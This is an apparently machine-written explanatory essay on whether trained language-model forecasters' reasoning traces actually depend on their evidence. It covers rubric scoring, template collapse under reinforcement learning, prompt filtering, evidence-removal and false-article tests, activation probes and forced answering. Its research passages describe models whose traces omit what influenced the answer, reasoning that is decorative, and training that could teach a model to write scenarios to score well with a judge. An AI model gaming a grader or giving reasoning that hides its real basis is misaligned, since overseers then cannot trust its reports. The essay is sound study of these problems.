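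In principle, this reward favours numbers that follow the evidence. Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026) prove in *AlphaBet* that, under rewards of this general type, an agent does best on average by reporting the probability its evidence supports. The proof does not cover the text before the number, and training does not always teach models to report that probability. In *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting*, Levy (2025) rewarded models on resolved questions and let them look things up in old versions of Wikipedia, but they ended up answering 50% to everything.

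The supply-chain model did much better than that. On 452 later questions, its Brier score was 0.0791, compared with 0.1433 before training and 0.1203 for GPT-5. Its calibration error, the average gap between its stated probabilities and how often shocks occurred, fell from 0.174 to 0.053.

Much of this improvement did not require reading the input. Shocks followed 14.9% of the training questions, and a forecaster that answered 14.9% every time would have scored 0.0952 on the test. The drop from 0.1433 to 0.0952 is three quarters of the total gain. Calibration is even weaker evidence that the model used the input. Shocks followed 10.4% of the test questions, so the constant forecast would have had a calibration error of about 0.045, slightly better than the trained model's.

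Still, the trained model must have used something in the input. Among the tenth of questions to which it gave the highest probabilities, 35% ended in a shock, compared with 13% for the untrained model, and a constant forecast cannot rank questions. What it used could have been the index values rather than the news, since Turtel and colleagues do not report a version without the news.

### What the rubric counts

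Turtel and colleagues also had a language model check each trace for six behaviours. The table gives the share of traces that contained each one.

| Behaviour | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Base-rate anchoring: mentions a baseline probability or typical frequency | 9% | 50% |
| Statistical modelling: treats the index as a random process | 48% | 100% |
| Explicit forecasting model: assumes, for example, that a trend continues | 25% | 96% |
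| Evidence linkage: connects specific evidence to the outcome | 67% | 70% |
| Probabilistic synthesis: combines several factors into a probability | 94% | 100% |
| Uncertainty refinement: revises an intermediate estimate | 33% | 100% |

The average number of behaviours per trace rose from 2.76 to 5.17 out of six. Hardly any of that increase came from evidence linkage, the only one that requires specific evidence. A model could produce the other five with much the same sentences for any product.

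The published example of a trained trace shows how hard it is to tell where a number came from. The index for waste products had just risen by 0.28, and a further rise of more than 0.46 would count as a shock. The model first assumed the next change would centre on 0.28, which gave a shock probability of about 0.35. It then assumed changes centre on zero, which gave 0.16. After weighing mixed news, it answered 0.30.

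The model would get 0.16 for furniture, for waste or for any country, even though the calculation uses the 0.46. Every question defines a shock as a rise of more than one standard deviation, and a normal distribution centred on zero puts about 16% of its values above that point. The 0.35 does depend on the case, since the same method would have given about 0.06 if the index had just fallen by 0.26.

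A forecaster can reasonably start from the same base rate every time, since it describes a whole class of cases. The mistake is stopping there when the file shows that this case is unusual. The 5% in the covenant example might be a fair rate for borrowers in general, but not for that firm. The rubric would give credit for base-rate anchoring either way, and even a phrase such as "rare event" can earn it. The rubric doesn't check whether the number came from the input or suits the case. Turtel and colleagues say that it measures whether these patterns are present, not whether they are correct.

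In *Belief-State Management Meets Rubric Rewards for Agentic Forecasting*, Chai, Liao and colleagues (2026) have a judge read the agent's searches along with its reasoning. The judge uses a rubric to score whether probabilities have a defensible basis and whether changes to them reflect the evidence, and a fabricated fact reduces the score for that stretch of work to −1. They train on these scores instead of outcomes, partly because outcomes reveal little about the reasoning. In 150 runs on 30 questions, forecasts with a detected reasoning error were right about as often as forecasts without one. In *WorldReasoner*, Chi, Chamoun and colleagues (2026) also score an agent's cited evidence separately from its probability, because a correct forecast can rest on fabricated evidence.

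A judge of this kind would probably penalize the covenant trace for its boilerplate 5% figure. But the rubric from Chai and colleagues also rewards considering competing scenarios, so training on it could itself teach a model to write scenarios to get a better score from the judge.

### A repeated layout with different content

Pilots and surgeons can use the same checklist every time and still pay attention to the case at hand. The checklist helps when they fill it in from that case. *From Narrative to Auditable Forecasts* (Cao, Du and colleagues, 2026) describes a forecasting system built on this principle. The agent first chooses a quantitative model, looks up its inputs, and runs code to get a base probability. It then lists developments that the model leaves out, drops any that overlap, and gives each remaining one a multiplier.

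The multipliers apply to odds, the chance that an event happens divided by the chance that it does not. Suppose a quarter of firms with very thin headroom breach their covenants, so the odds of a breach are 1 to 3. If a run of falling earnings is three times as common among firms that go on to breach as among those that do not, the odds for a firm with such a run are 3 × 1/3 = 1, or a 50% chance.

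With GPT-5.4, this layout improved the Brier score on questions from the prediction market Polymarket from 0.134 to 0.123, compared with an agent that searched and reasoned freely. On another market, Kalshi, the score improved from 0.103 to 0.087. When the agent had to forecast whether a share price would land in a given range, it used the same type of calculation 91.8% of the time. The content still varied, because the agent estimated volatility sometimes from option prices, sometimes from past price movements and sometimes from both. The base probabilities alone were more accurate than the market's, though the forecasts might look like boilerplate to a reader who saw only their layout.

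The multipliers are less well supported than the base probability, because the model chooses them by judgement and could pick ones that lead to an answer it was already likely to give. A language model that reviewed share-price forecasts after the outcomes were known rated 73% of the adjustments as in the right direction and 66% as about the right size.

This method helped, whereas the Bayesian prompt did harm, though both start from a prior and update it. The results are only loosely comparable, since Cao and colleagues used newer models and gave them search and code. The earlier models had only the question, so they had to make up both the prior and the strength of each update. The procedure probably helps when the forecaster has data to put into it, and otherwise mainly adds steps at which to guess.

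## Reasoning that stops varying with the input

Turtel and colleagues applied their rubric to their trained forecaster's traces one at a time. Boilerplate is much easier to spot when traces are compared and the same paragraph appears for sixty different firms. In *RAGEN-2*, Wang, Gui and colleagues (2026) automated this kind of comparison for language-model agents during training. They found that an agent's reasoning can keep varying from one attempt to the next while losing its connection to the problem. They called this template collapse.

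The agents learned by reinforcement learning, the method Turtel and colleagues used for their forecaster. Researchers had already seen reasoning decay under this kind of training. In *GTR*, Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained models that can read images to play a card game where the player combines cards to make 24. Partway through training, a model would write "I should append '10' to the current formula" whatever the state of the game. A larger model and twice as much training did not fix this. *RAGEN* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025), an earlier paper by much of the RAGEN-2 team, described agents that settled into repetitive phrases, and listed a drop in entropy, a measure of variety, among the signs. RAGEN-2's main claim is that entropy can stay high while the reasoning collapses.

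### Two kinds of variety

Entropy is measured in bits. A fair coin toss has 1 bit of entropy, and a choice among four equally likely options has 2. Wang and colleagues write X for the input and Z for the reasoning trace. H(Z) is the entropy of the traces across all inputs. The conditional entropy, H(Z|X), is the variety that remains among repeated attempts at the same input. The mutual information, I(X;Z), is how much a trace reveals about which input it came from. The three are related by a standard identity:

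H(Z) = I(X;Z) + H(Z|X)

Suppose a model sees two equally likely inputs, a failing firm and a thriving one, and uses four wordings for its base case equally often overall. The total entropy of the wordings is then 2 bits, but it can divide in different ways.

| How the model picks a wording | Total entropy | Mutual information | Conditional entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any of the four, whichever firm it sees | 2 bits | 0 bits | 2 bits |
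| Two wordings for the failing firm, two others for the thriving one | 2 bits | 1 bit | 1 bit |

The first model has collapsed, since its wording carries no information about the firm. It also has the higher conditional entropy, so a developer who measured only how much attempts at the same input vary would think it was the healthier model.

Collapse can also be partial. Wang and colleagues prove that if a share α of a model's traces comes from a pool that ignores the input, the mutual information falls to at most (1 − α) times its earlier value. It can fall well below that bound. If the second model picks at random from all four wordings half the time, its mutual information drops from 1 bit to about 0.19 bits, while the bound is 0.5 bits.

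High or low values of the two terms give four regimes, which Wang and colleagues name as follows.

| Regime | Conditional entropy | Mutual information | What the traces look like |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diverse reasoning | High | High | Varied between attempts, and suited to the input |
| Template collapse | High | Low | Varied between attempts, but much the same mix for every input |
| Compressed reasoning | Low | High | Nearly fixed for each input, but different across inputs |
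| Low-entropy collapse | Low | Low | Nearly the same text every time |

Compressed reasoning is not always a fault. A model that writes almost the same sound analysis each time it sees a given firm's accounts has low conditional entropy, and a bank would probably want that consistency.

A rigid layout is not evidence of collapse either. *R^3* (2026), which concerns training robots to reason in natural language, compared traces on 30 scenes at several stages of training. After an intermediate stage, all the traces followed a rigid template. After reinforcement learning, they kept the template but did more explicit planning based on the state of the scene. Correct formatting is not evidence against collapse, though, since some RAGEN-2 runs kept almost perfect formatting while their mutual information was low.

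### Scoring every trace against every prompt

Nobody can calculate the true mutual information for long texts, because there are far too many possible traces. Wang and colleagues estimate it from the attempts that training produces anyway. A language model assigns a probability to each next piece of text, so it can score an existing trace as though it were about to write it, even after a prompt that had nothing to do with it. The procedure has four steps:

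1. Take a batch of prompts and several traces for each one, leaving out the actions the agent took.
2. Score every trace against every prompt in the batch, including the prompt that produced it.
3. For each trace, take the logarithm of its likelihood under its own prompt, subtract the logarithm of its average likelihood under all the prompts, and divide by the length of the trace.
4. Average the result over all the traces.

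If the traces don't depend on their prompts, the matched likelihood equals the average and the estimate is zero. In the example with two firms, a wording used only for the failing firm has a likelihood of 0.5 given that firm's prompt and 0 given the other firm's, so the average is 0.25. The matched likelihood is twice the average, which gives 1 bit before dividing by length.

The same scores give a simpler measure, retrieval accuracy, which is the share of traces that are more likely under their own prompt than under any other. In an earlier version of the work, *Understanding Reasoning Collapse in Multi-Turn Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Gui and colleagues describe each trace as a search query for the prompt that produced it. With 64 prompts, guessing would find the right one 1.56% of the time. The main experiments used batches of eight prompts with 16 attempts each, so guessing would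 be right 12.5% of the time.

Most of these experiments trained Qwen2.5-3B, an open model with 3 billion parameters. In runs without a remedy, estimates of mutual information fell early in training, before the success rate did, while conditional entropy stayed high. The traces also got shorter in all eight environments where the researchers tracked length. They call the shortening a sign of collapse, but it is weak evidence by itself, since an agent that has learned a puzzle may simply need fewer words.

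Collapse was sometimes incomplete. In one unfiltered run on Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes onto targets, retrieval accuracy was 54% when the agent performed best, far above chance, though the agent's success rate fell below 1% at some other point in the run.

### Stock traces with good answers

An agent that has to plan several moves may perform worse when its reasoning stops depending on the board, but on other tasks the answer can improve while the trace becomes useless. In *Translation with Thought*, Ye, Fu and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning to train a model to reason before translating. Its traces soon shrank to stock announcements, such as "I will translate this Chinese sentence into English", sometimes with a few words about finding the key phrases. Three such sentences made up about 73% of the traces for Chinese-to-English translation. Translation quality improved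 during the same training, so the reasoning was evidently boilerplate and probably decorative too. Because the traces used so few wordings, this is closer to low-entropy collapse than to template collapse.

*Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026) reports a case closer to forecasting. Training on written reasoning had left models with poor accuracy, and reinforcement learning mostly restored their accuracy. In one run, however, the reasoning became incoherent partway through training and then disappeared, while the model kept receiving rewards for its format. Models that had first learned from example traces kept coherent reasoning under one training algorithm, but their traces tended to shrink under another. Rewarding a forecaster for being right therefore doesn't guarantee that it will keep writing coherent reasoning.

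### Why training might produce templates

Wang and colleagues attribute template collapse to prompts on which every attempt earns about the same reward. If eight of 16 attempts at a puzzle succeed, the model can learn from the difference between the successes and the failures, but if all 16 fail, no attempt scores above average and the rewards provide no signal for improvement.

The push that comes from rewards is called the task gradient. Wang and colleagues prove an upper limit on its size:

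size of task gradient ≤ √(reward variance) × typical sensitivity of the model

Reward variance measures how much rewards differ among attempts at the same prompt, and sensitivity measures how much a trace's probability changes when the model's parameters change. The limit is proportional to the square root of the reward variance. With rewards of 0 or 1, that square root is 0.5 when half the attempts succeed, about 0.24 when one in 16 does, and 0 when none do.

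Training usually also includes regularisation terms, which do not depend on the reward. One is a penalty for drifting from an earlier version of the model, measured by Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. Another is an entropy bonus, meant to keep the model trying different things. When the task gradient is weak, these terms make up most of the update. The entropy bonus could plausibly cause template collapse, because it rewards variety among attempts at one input without requiring different inputs to get different reasoning.

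To check this, the researchers sorted prompts into six groups by reward variance. The task gradient grew with the variance, while the regularisation gradient stayed about the same. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) also found that when every attempt at a mathematics problem earns the same reward, the KL penalty dominates the update. Such prompts are common early in training. *Rollout-Level Advantage-Prioritized Experience Replay for GRPO* (2026) found that eight attempts at a prompt included both right and wrong answers for only about 34% of prompts with a 0.6-billion-parameter model, and for 44% to 49% with larger models.

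This is good evidence that low-variance prompts give a weak signal, but it is less clear that regularisation then turns the reasoning into templates. The KL penalty seems an especially unlikely cause, because it holds the model near an earlier version whose reasoning may well have depended on the input. Wang and colleagues prove that a model that stays close to its reference version also keeps a similar amount of mutual information. In their runs, adding KL or entropy regularisation kept the estimates of mutual information stable, though one might expect them to fall if regularisation produced templates. Ye and colleagues' translation traces also collapsed with or without a KL penalty.

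Random noise in the task gradient is another possible cause. Wang and colleagues say in one place that this gradient nearly vanishes for the lowest-variance prompts, and in another that it is substantial but carries almost no useful signal. If the second description is right, much of the damage could come from the model learning from noise. Their theory allows for both kinds of noise, but the gradient measurements do not establish how much each contributes.

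### Training on one quartile at a time

In a more direct experiment, the researchers sorted the Sokoban prompts by reward variance and trained four models, each on only one quarter of the prompts.

| Prompts used for training | Success rate | Estimate of mutual information | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest reward variance | 21.1% | 0.95 | 2.02 |
| Second quarter | 19.5% | 0.93 | 1.53 |
| Third quarter | 10.7% | 0.81 | 1.41 |
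| Lowest reward variance | 11.0% | 0.73 | 1.87 |

The estimate of mutual information fell at every step. Wang and colleagues say the success rate did too, but it was nearly the same in the bottom two groups. This is unsurprising because nearly all the prompts in those groups had a variance close to zero. Entropy would have been a poor guide to grounding, since it was higher in the worst-grounded model than in the second-best.

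This is stronger evidence than a correlation, but reward variance was not the only difference between the groups. A puzzle on which all attempts do equally badly is probably hard, so the models may also have trained on puzzles of different difficulty. Difficulty also matters apart from its link to reward variance. The study of mathematics problems found that a lucky shortcut can earn reward on very hard problems, and training then reinforces it.

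Wang and colleagues also compared many runs with different settings, using a rank correlation that ranges from −1 to +1. The best version of their mutual-information estimate correlated with success at +0.39, while the entropy measures correlated at between −0.11 and −0.14. Mutual information is the better monitor, but its correlation with success is only moderate, so there can be large exceptions.

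When the researchers selected training prompts by response length, retrieval accuracy reached 91% but the best success rate was only 16%. In another run, retrieval accuracy was 36% and success reached 45%, the highest in that set of experiments. Reasoning that is specific to its input can therefore still be bad, and an agent can do well even when its reasoning is hard to match to its input.

### Filtering out uninformative prompts

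The proposed remedy is to skip prompts that provide little training signal. After each round of attempts, the training program ranks the prompts by reward variance and keeps the top ones until they account for 90% of the total variance. If eight prompts have variances of 5, 4, 0.5, 0.3, 0.1, 0.1, 0 and 0, the first two make up 9 of the total of 10, so the program trains only on those two. This also cut the time per training step by 26% to 41%.

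The table shows the best success rate, in per cent, without and with filtering for five of the 11 setups. PPO and GRPO are training algorithms. FrozenLake is a game about crossing slippery ice without falling into holes, MetaMathQA is a set of mathematics questions, and Countdown is a game in which the player uses arithmetic to reach a target number.

| Setup | Sokoban | FrozenLake | MetaMathQA | Countdown |
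|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B, PPO | 12.9 → 28.9 | 67.0 → 77.9 | 92.6 → 93.2 | 97.9 → 97.9 |
| Qwen2.5-3B, GRPO | 12.1 → 21.1 | 70.9 → 67.9 | 91.2 → 92.4 | 95.7 → 97.9 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B, PPO | 3.3 → 26.2 | 19.5 → 19.5 | 10.0 → 9.8 | 23.0 → 22.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, PPO | 42.4 → 47.3 | 85.0 → 84.4 | 84.0 → 95.7 | 97.7 → 98.0 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, PPO | 24.4 → 43.2 | 84.6 → 84.4 | 86.1 → 89.8 | 99.2 → 98.0 |

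The 11 setups give 40 such comparisons. Success rose in 30, stayed the same in two and fell by at most 3 points in eight. The average rose in every setup. The largest gain was on FrozenLake with images as input, from 19.5% to 79.0%.

Many of the smaller changes could be due to chance. Each success rate comes from 512 test problems, so a rate near 70% has a standard error of about 2 points, and runs also differ from one another. For Qwen2.5-3B on Sokoban, the published results range from about 13% to 24% without filtering, depending partly on how the researchers divided the attempts among prompts, and from about 24% to 38% with this 90% filter. Filtering helped in every like-for-like comparison, by about 3 to 20 points.

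The filter works best when some prompts have much more reward variance than others, as on Sokoban. In a FrozenLake run where the variances were similar, filtering mostly threw away usable data, and success fell by 5 points.

Filtering also works less well when luck determines the rewards. Wang and colleagues varied how often the FrozenLake agent slipped in a random direction. Filtering kept a clear advantage with up to 50% randomness, but the advantage disappeared at 80% to 100%. At that point, two equally good attempts can earn different rewards, so high reward variance no longer means there is something to learn.

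Discarding prompts may not be the best response to a weak signal. *No Prompt Left Behind* (Le, 2026) presents a way to learn from prompts on which every attempt earns the same reward. On six mathematics benchmarks, it consistently beat methods that filter those prompts out, and it improved accuracy over plain GRPO by up to 8.61 points. These accuracy gains do not establish that the reasoning stayed tied to the input. Wei and colleagues instead had a second model correct each of their card-playing agents' thoughts during training.

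### From puzzles to forecasts

The models in the main results table had 0.5 to 7 billion parameters, which is very small by current standards. They were tested on grid puzzles and mathematics, and the other experiments cover web navigation, search and coding. None of the tasks involves forecasting. Larger models may be less prone to template collapse, or may have a form of it that is harder to see.

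The proposed cause could also apply to a forecaster, although rewards behave differently there. Suppose a stock base case leads every attempt at the covenant question to an answer of 11% or 12%. Under the logarithmic reward that Turtel and colleagues used, the attempts would score −0.117 or −0.128 if the firm stayed within its covenant. Because the base case makes the scores nearly equal, the task gradient would be weak and training could do little to correct it. Some algorithms rescale such small differences to a standard size, but Wang and colleagues show that this can also magnify noise.

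Luck can also favour the wrong forecast, although it cannot make two identical forecasts score differently, because all the attempts at a forecasting question share one outcome. If the true chance of a breach is 43%, an attempt that answers 10% will score better than one that answers 50% whenever there is no breach, which is 57% of the time. Judged by reward variance, this question would count as informative even when training on its outcome would reinforce the worse forecast.

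### Measuring the base case itself

Cross-scoring requires no training, so a researcher could use it on a finished model's three-case traces. But applying it to whole traces could easily give the wrong impression.

Suppose a bank asks a model about 64 firms, and every trace begins with the firm's name followed by the same stock base case. The name has a probability of 0.9 after that firm's file and 0.0001 after any other. The rest of the text is equally likely after all 64 files, so it cancels out. The matched likelihood is then about 63.6 times the average, which is 5.99 bits before dividing by length, out of a maximum of 6 bits for 64 prompts. Retrieval accuracy would be 100%, even though the base case is the same in every trace.

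Replacing each name with "the firm" in both the files and the traces would reduce the score to zero. Industries, places and dates can also identify a firm, so they may need masking too. The earnings and debt figures should stay in the files, because the base case should use them as evidence. However, a trace that copies those figures and then gives a stock base case would still score well.

To deal with the copied figures, the researcher would score only the base-case sentence, placing it directly after each file without the rest of the trace. If the rest were included, an earlier line such as "earnings have fallen for three quarters" would already make the base case predictable, and the sentence might look equally likely after every file even though it was well grounded.

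A sentence can also score low when it is grounded in the input, because ordinary firms in the same position should often get the same base case. Suppose half of the 64 firms have falling earnings and half have rising earnings, and the model writes one of two base cases accordingly. The base case then narrows the search only to 32 firms. It provides 1 of a possible 6 bits, and retrieval accuracy is about 3.1%, hardly above the 1.56% expected by chance.

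Retrieval accuracy therefore suits this purpose better when the files differ only in the evidence that matters. A researcher could copy one firm's file and change only the earnings, so that they rise instead of fall. Chance accuracy would then be 50%, and a stock sentence about steady trading would do no better. If the base-case sentence reliably matched its own version of the file, the difference could only have come from the earnings. This more controlled comparison resembles removing a piece of evidence from the prompt, but it would not show whether the final probability depended on the base-case sentence.

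## A forecasting model tested by removing its evidence and by skipping its reasoning

In *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say*, Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues (2026) tested whether the answers of a model trained for forecasting depended on the news articles it was given, by deleting an article and asking the question again. They also added false articles, read the model's internal activations, and made a larger version of the model answer without reasoning. These tests bear on both links in the covenant example, from the input to the reasoning and from the reasoning to the answer, although the researchers did not look for base, adverse and favourable cases.

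The two models are Eternis-Forecaster 8B and 32B, with 8 and 32 billion parameters. Eternis made the smaller one by further training the open model Qwen3-8B with reinforcement learning on forecasting questions. Most of the tests used only one of the two models, so a result for one may not hold for the other.

| Test | Model | Cases |
|---|---|---|
| Remove one article | 8B | 1,303 removals across 354 questions |
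| Add a false article | 8B | 489 questions |
| Read internal activations after either change | 8B | The same 1,792 cases |
| Answer without reasoning | 32B | Three sets of questions |

In *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning To Predict the Future*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) built the OpenForesight dataset by having language models turn news reports into questions, such as who will be confirmed as prime minister of Ukraine by 17 July 2025. The forecasting model is given the question, some background and usually a few earlier news articles. It writes its reasoning, a short answer, and its estimated probability that the answer is correct.

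That probability can therefore refer to different events. For example, if deleting an article makes the model switch from one candidate at 60% to another at 60%, Sarfati and colleagues would record no change, because they compare only the stated probabilities.

### Removing one article at a time

Evidence ablation means removing a piece of evidence to see what changes. Sarfati and colleagues took the 354 questions that came with at least one article, removed the articles one at a time, and renumbered the rest. The 8B model answered the original prompt and each altered prompt three times. The forecast change is the difference between the average probability with the article and the average without it. If the three original answers are 50%, 55% and 60%, and the three without the article are 40%, 45% and 50%, the forecast has changed by 10 percentage points.

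Measuring a change in the reasoning is harder because the model words its trace differently each time, even when the prompt stays the same. The researchers measured the average similarity among the three original traces, then subtracted the similarity between those traces and the ones written without the article. For example, similarities of 0.40 and 0.34 give a reasoning change of 0.06. A result of zero or below means the wording changed no more than it does by chance.

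Changes in the forecast and changes in the reasoning were only weakly related, with a rank correlation of 0.215 on a scale from −1 to +1. Removing an article moved the forecast by more than 5 percentage points in 460 of the 1,303 removals. In 107 of those 460 (23%), the reasoning did not change beyond the noise level. Taken at face value, the article influenced the answer in these cases without detectably changing the trace.

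Some of the 107 cases probably arose by chance, because the researchers adjusted only the reasoning measure for sampling noise. They planned to check whether the forecast changes exceeded ordinary variation between runs, but they report no result for that check. If the stated probability had a standard deviation of 5 points from run to run, the difference between two three-run averages would have a standard deviation of about 4.1 points. That difference would exceed 5 points 22% of the time even if the article had no effect, or in about 287 of the 1,303 removals. In roughly half of those, the change in wording would be at or below the noise level, giving more than 140 apparently silent cases.

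Noise cannot easily explain the whole result, though. If it did, 22% of removals would pass the 5-point threshold, but 35% did. If the articles had no effect, about half of the removals that passed would also be silent, but only 23% were. Some articles evidently influenced the forecast, but it is uncertain how many did so silently. Noise also tends to weaken correlations, so the true one between forecast and reasoning may be higher than 0.215.

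The similarity score is also a problem, because it averages word overlap with overlap in character sequences, and neither measures meaning. For example, "In the base case trading stabilises and the firm stays within its covenant" and "In the base case trading deteriorates and the firm breaches its covenant" make opposite predictions but share nine of their 14 distinct words, a word overlap of 0.64. "We expect steady business, with no breach" agrees with the first sentence but shares no words with it, so their word overlap is zero. A trace could therefore reverse its base case and still count as silent, especially if the reversal is one sentence in a long text.

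### When the forecast does not move

The other 843 removals moved the forecast by 5 points or less. The model may still have used those articles, since another article may have contained the same fact. Yuan, Yao and colleagues (2026) studied this problem in *One Fact, Many Places*, using long documents with charts and tables. They took questions that a model had answered correctly and whose key fact appeared in more than one place. Depending on the model, 41% to 56% of the correct answers stayed correct when the researchers masked only the annotated location but became wrong when they masked every copy.

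A conclusion can also have several independent grounds. In *Do Language Models Rethink After Retraction?*, Park, Lim and Choi (2026) gave models a rule to choose the candidate with priority or, if there was none, the one with the highest score. They then withdrew the priority. Ten models answered correctly 93.1% of the time on average when the answer should have changed, but only 46.7% of the time when the same candidate also had the highest score and the answer should have stayed the same. The models often dropped the conclusion along with the withdrawn reason. A model that changes its forecast after evidence is removed may therefore be overreacting, particularly if the researcher announces the removal in the conversation, as Park and colleagues did. Sarfati and colleagues avoided announcing it by starting again with a shortened prompt.

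Finally, the answer may come from the model's memory. In *Evaluating and Improving Evidence-Grounded Fact-Checking in LLMs via Multi-Round Evidence Ablation*, Deng, Cao and colleagues (2026) had models check claims and cite the sentences they relied on, then removed those sentences and asked again. On one set of claims, GPT-4o-mini kept about 45% of its original accuracy after the first removal and 22% after the fourth, even though it should have replied that it lacked enough information. Some supporting sentences may have remained after the first round, but Deng and colleagues attribute much of the retained accuracy to memorised knowledge.

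A forecasting model cannot have memorized an event that happened after its training, but general knowledge of a firm's industry could keep its forecast steady just as memorization would.

### Adding a false article

In the opposite test, the researchers added one misleading article to each of 489 prompts. Claude Sonnet 4 wrote the articles, and a Claude Sonnet model judged whether each trace mentioned the misleading article and whether it accepted, weighed or rejected it.

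| | Reasoning mentioned the article | Reasoning did not mention it |
|---|---|---|
| Forecast adopted the false evidence | 81.2% | 2.5% |
| Forecast resisted it | 14.7% | 1.6% |

The 8B model's forecasts clearly depend on the input, and its reasoning usually mentions the false article when the forecast follows it. But Sarfati and colleagues also found that the model treated any plausible article as strong evidence, whatever its quality, so a base case can rest on a fabricated report.

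A citation would be weaker evidence that the model used a source if the forecast had not changed. In *Cited but Unused*, Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026) replaced a fact in the retrieved passages with a false value to see which answers came from the passages and which from memory. In the four larger models they tested, 89% to 100% of the answers from memory still included a citation. Likewise, a model whose covenant trace mentions the earnings report may not have used it.

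The silent rates of 23% and 2.5% have different denominators, so comparing them directly does not show that the model leaves the influence of real articles unmentioned more often than that of false ones. The 23% is a share of the 460 removals that moved the forecast, while the 2.5% is a share of all 489 questions. The first rate is 8.2% when calculated over all 1,303 removals, and the second is 2.9% when calculated over the 409 questions on which the model adopted the false evidence.

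The rates would measure different things even if their denominators matched. In the removal test, a case counts as silent if the wording hardly changes. In the false-article test, a question counts as silent only if none of its three traces mentions the article, so a single mention makes it count as open. The silent rate for false articles rises to 3.8% when each trace is counted separately. The false articles were also written to mislead, so there was more reason to discuss them in a trace than to discuss a minor real article.

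### Reading the model's internal activations

Researchers can use probes to look for an article's influence without relying on the wording of the trace. As a language model processes text, each of its layers produces long lists of numbers called activations. A probe is a small classifier trained to predict something from those numbers while the model stays unchanged. Guillaume Alain and Yoshua Bengio introduced the linear version in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (2016).

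Sarfati and colleagues trained probes to predict whether the 8B model's answer would be correct. Each probe combines the activations from the prompt and the trace into a summary, multiplies each number in the summary by a learned weight, and adds up the results. It converts the total, z, into a probability with the formula 1/(1 + e^−z), so a total of 0 gives 50% and a total of 2 gives 88%. The output is therefore something like an estimate of the model's chance of being right, and it doesn't show the reasons for the forecast or the content of a base case.

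The best-calibrated probe of the model's activations had a calibration error of 0.044, compared with 0.093 for the model's stated probabilities. The main problem with the stated probabilities was that they were too high. When the model stated about 93%, it was right only 70% of the time. But the probe was no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Given one of each, it ranked the right answer higher 75.6% of the time, compared with 75.8% for the stated probabilities.

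To look for hidden influence, the researchers compared another probe's output before and after each removal or addition. Across all 1,792 cases, the size of the change in the probe's output had a rank correlation of 0.565 with the size of the change in the forecast. The probe's output and the forecast changed in the same direction in 83.6% of cases, and in 78.5% of the 107 apparently silent removals.

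The correlations that Sarfati and colleagues contrast, 0.565 and the 0.215 for reasoning text, are not directly comparable. The 0.215 comes only from removals, while the 0.565 also includes the false articles, which moved most forecasts. Mixing strong and weak interventions can raise a correlation. The 83.6% also needs a baseline, because if most of the changes were in the same direction, always guessing that direction would also do well.

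The probes are not independent of the trace either, since their input activations can reflect text the model has just written. If the model writes "very likely" in one run and "likely" in another, both the probe's output and the stated probability could shift while the word-overlap score barely changes. Some cases labelled silent may therefore involve a small but visible change in the reasoning.

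Information in the activations may also have no effect on the answer. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, probing alone is not an appropriate basis for claiming that a model uses a property. Researchers can test for use by removing the information from the activations and checking whether the output changes. In another test, described in *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (2026), experimenters use a probe to find a direction in the activations that encodes the answer before the reasoning starts, then push the model along that direction. Sarfati and colleagues only read the activations, so their probe can flag forecasts worth checking but cannot establish what caused them.

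The name "lie detector" seems too strong for the probe. The speaker in *Cognitive Dissonance*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, argues that when a probe and a model's output disagree, it is probably because they reach a prediction by different routes, not because the model is lying about hidden knowledge. A trace that leaves out an influential article is incomplete, but the omission can be explained without an intention to deceive.

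### Answering without the reasoning

Forced answering tests whether a model needs its reasoning to reach its answer. For the 32B model, the researchers inserted an empty reasoning block and opened the answer section, so the model had to answer at once. They ran each question ten times this way and ten times with normal reasoning, then compared the forced answer with the most common reasoned answer.

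The two matched on 67% of the questions in the main test set, 64% in a set of Al Jazeera questions from late 2025, and 56% in another Al Jazeera set from early 2026. The early-2026 prompts contained no retrieved articles, which may be one reason for the lower match rate, although the questions also differed.

These figures could understate how often the answer comes before the reasoning, because reasoned answers vary between runs. Even two batches of reasoned answers to the same question would not always have the same most common answer. Sarfati and colleagues do not report how often two such batches would match. That rate would be a natural ceiling for the 67%. In a separate test of the smaller 8B model, at most 66% of the reasoned answers to a question matched the most common one, even at the least random setting.

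The model's stated confidence barely depended on its reasoning. Across questions, average confidence with reasoning and average confidence without it had a rank correlation of 0.90 on the main set and 0.87 and 0.78 on the other two. Skipping the reasoning did not generally raise or lower confidence. Reasoning improved accuracy by 1.9 percentage points on the main set and by less on the other two.

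The researchers also read the probabilities the model gave to different answers before reasoning. On about two-thirds of the questions, reasoning made the leading candidate more probable. When the forced answer was wrong, reasoning corrected it only 4% of the time and kept the same wrong answer 72% of the time. The correct answer was usually not among the early candidates.

Reasoning may have helped so little because many of the questions depended on a missing fact. If no article mentions the person who will become prime minister, longer reasoning may not supply the name. When the early probabilities were spread most widely across candidates, the forced answers were right only 9% of the time and the reasoned ones 13%. When the probabilities were most concentrated, the figures were 54% and 56%. Sarfati and colleagues used this pattern to let the model skip its reasoning on questions where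 its answer already seemed settled, which cut the generated text by 30% to 47% with no measurable loss of accuracy.

Reasoning might help more with a covenant forecast, because the model has to combine several figures into a probability. Eternis also trained these models specifically for forecasting, so they may have learned to settle on an answer unusually early. The researchers replicated the calibration result on two models from another family, but did not repeat the forced-answering or removal tests on them. Larger general-purpose models could behave differently.

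An early answer can still be a good one. The 8B model was right 86% to 94% of the time when the articles contained the correct answer, and 26% to 33% of the time when they did not. This is a correlation, and questions with the answer in the news may be easier in other ways. But it is consistent with the model finding the answer while reading the prompt and then writing reasoning around it, in which case the reasoning would be post-hoc even though the answer was grounded in the articles.

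The reasoning could also be logically sound. *Drop the Act* (2026) separates two questions: whether a model keeps writing after its answer can already be extracted, and whether the written premises entail that answer. A covenant trace could give a valid argument for 43% after the model had settled on that figure.

### Deleting the earnings report and skipping the scenarios

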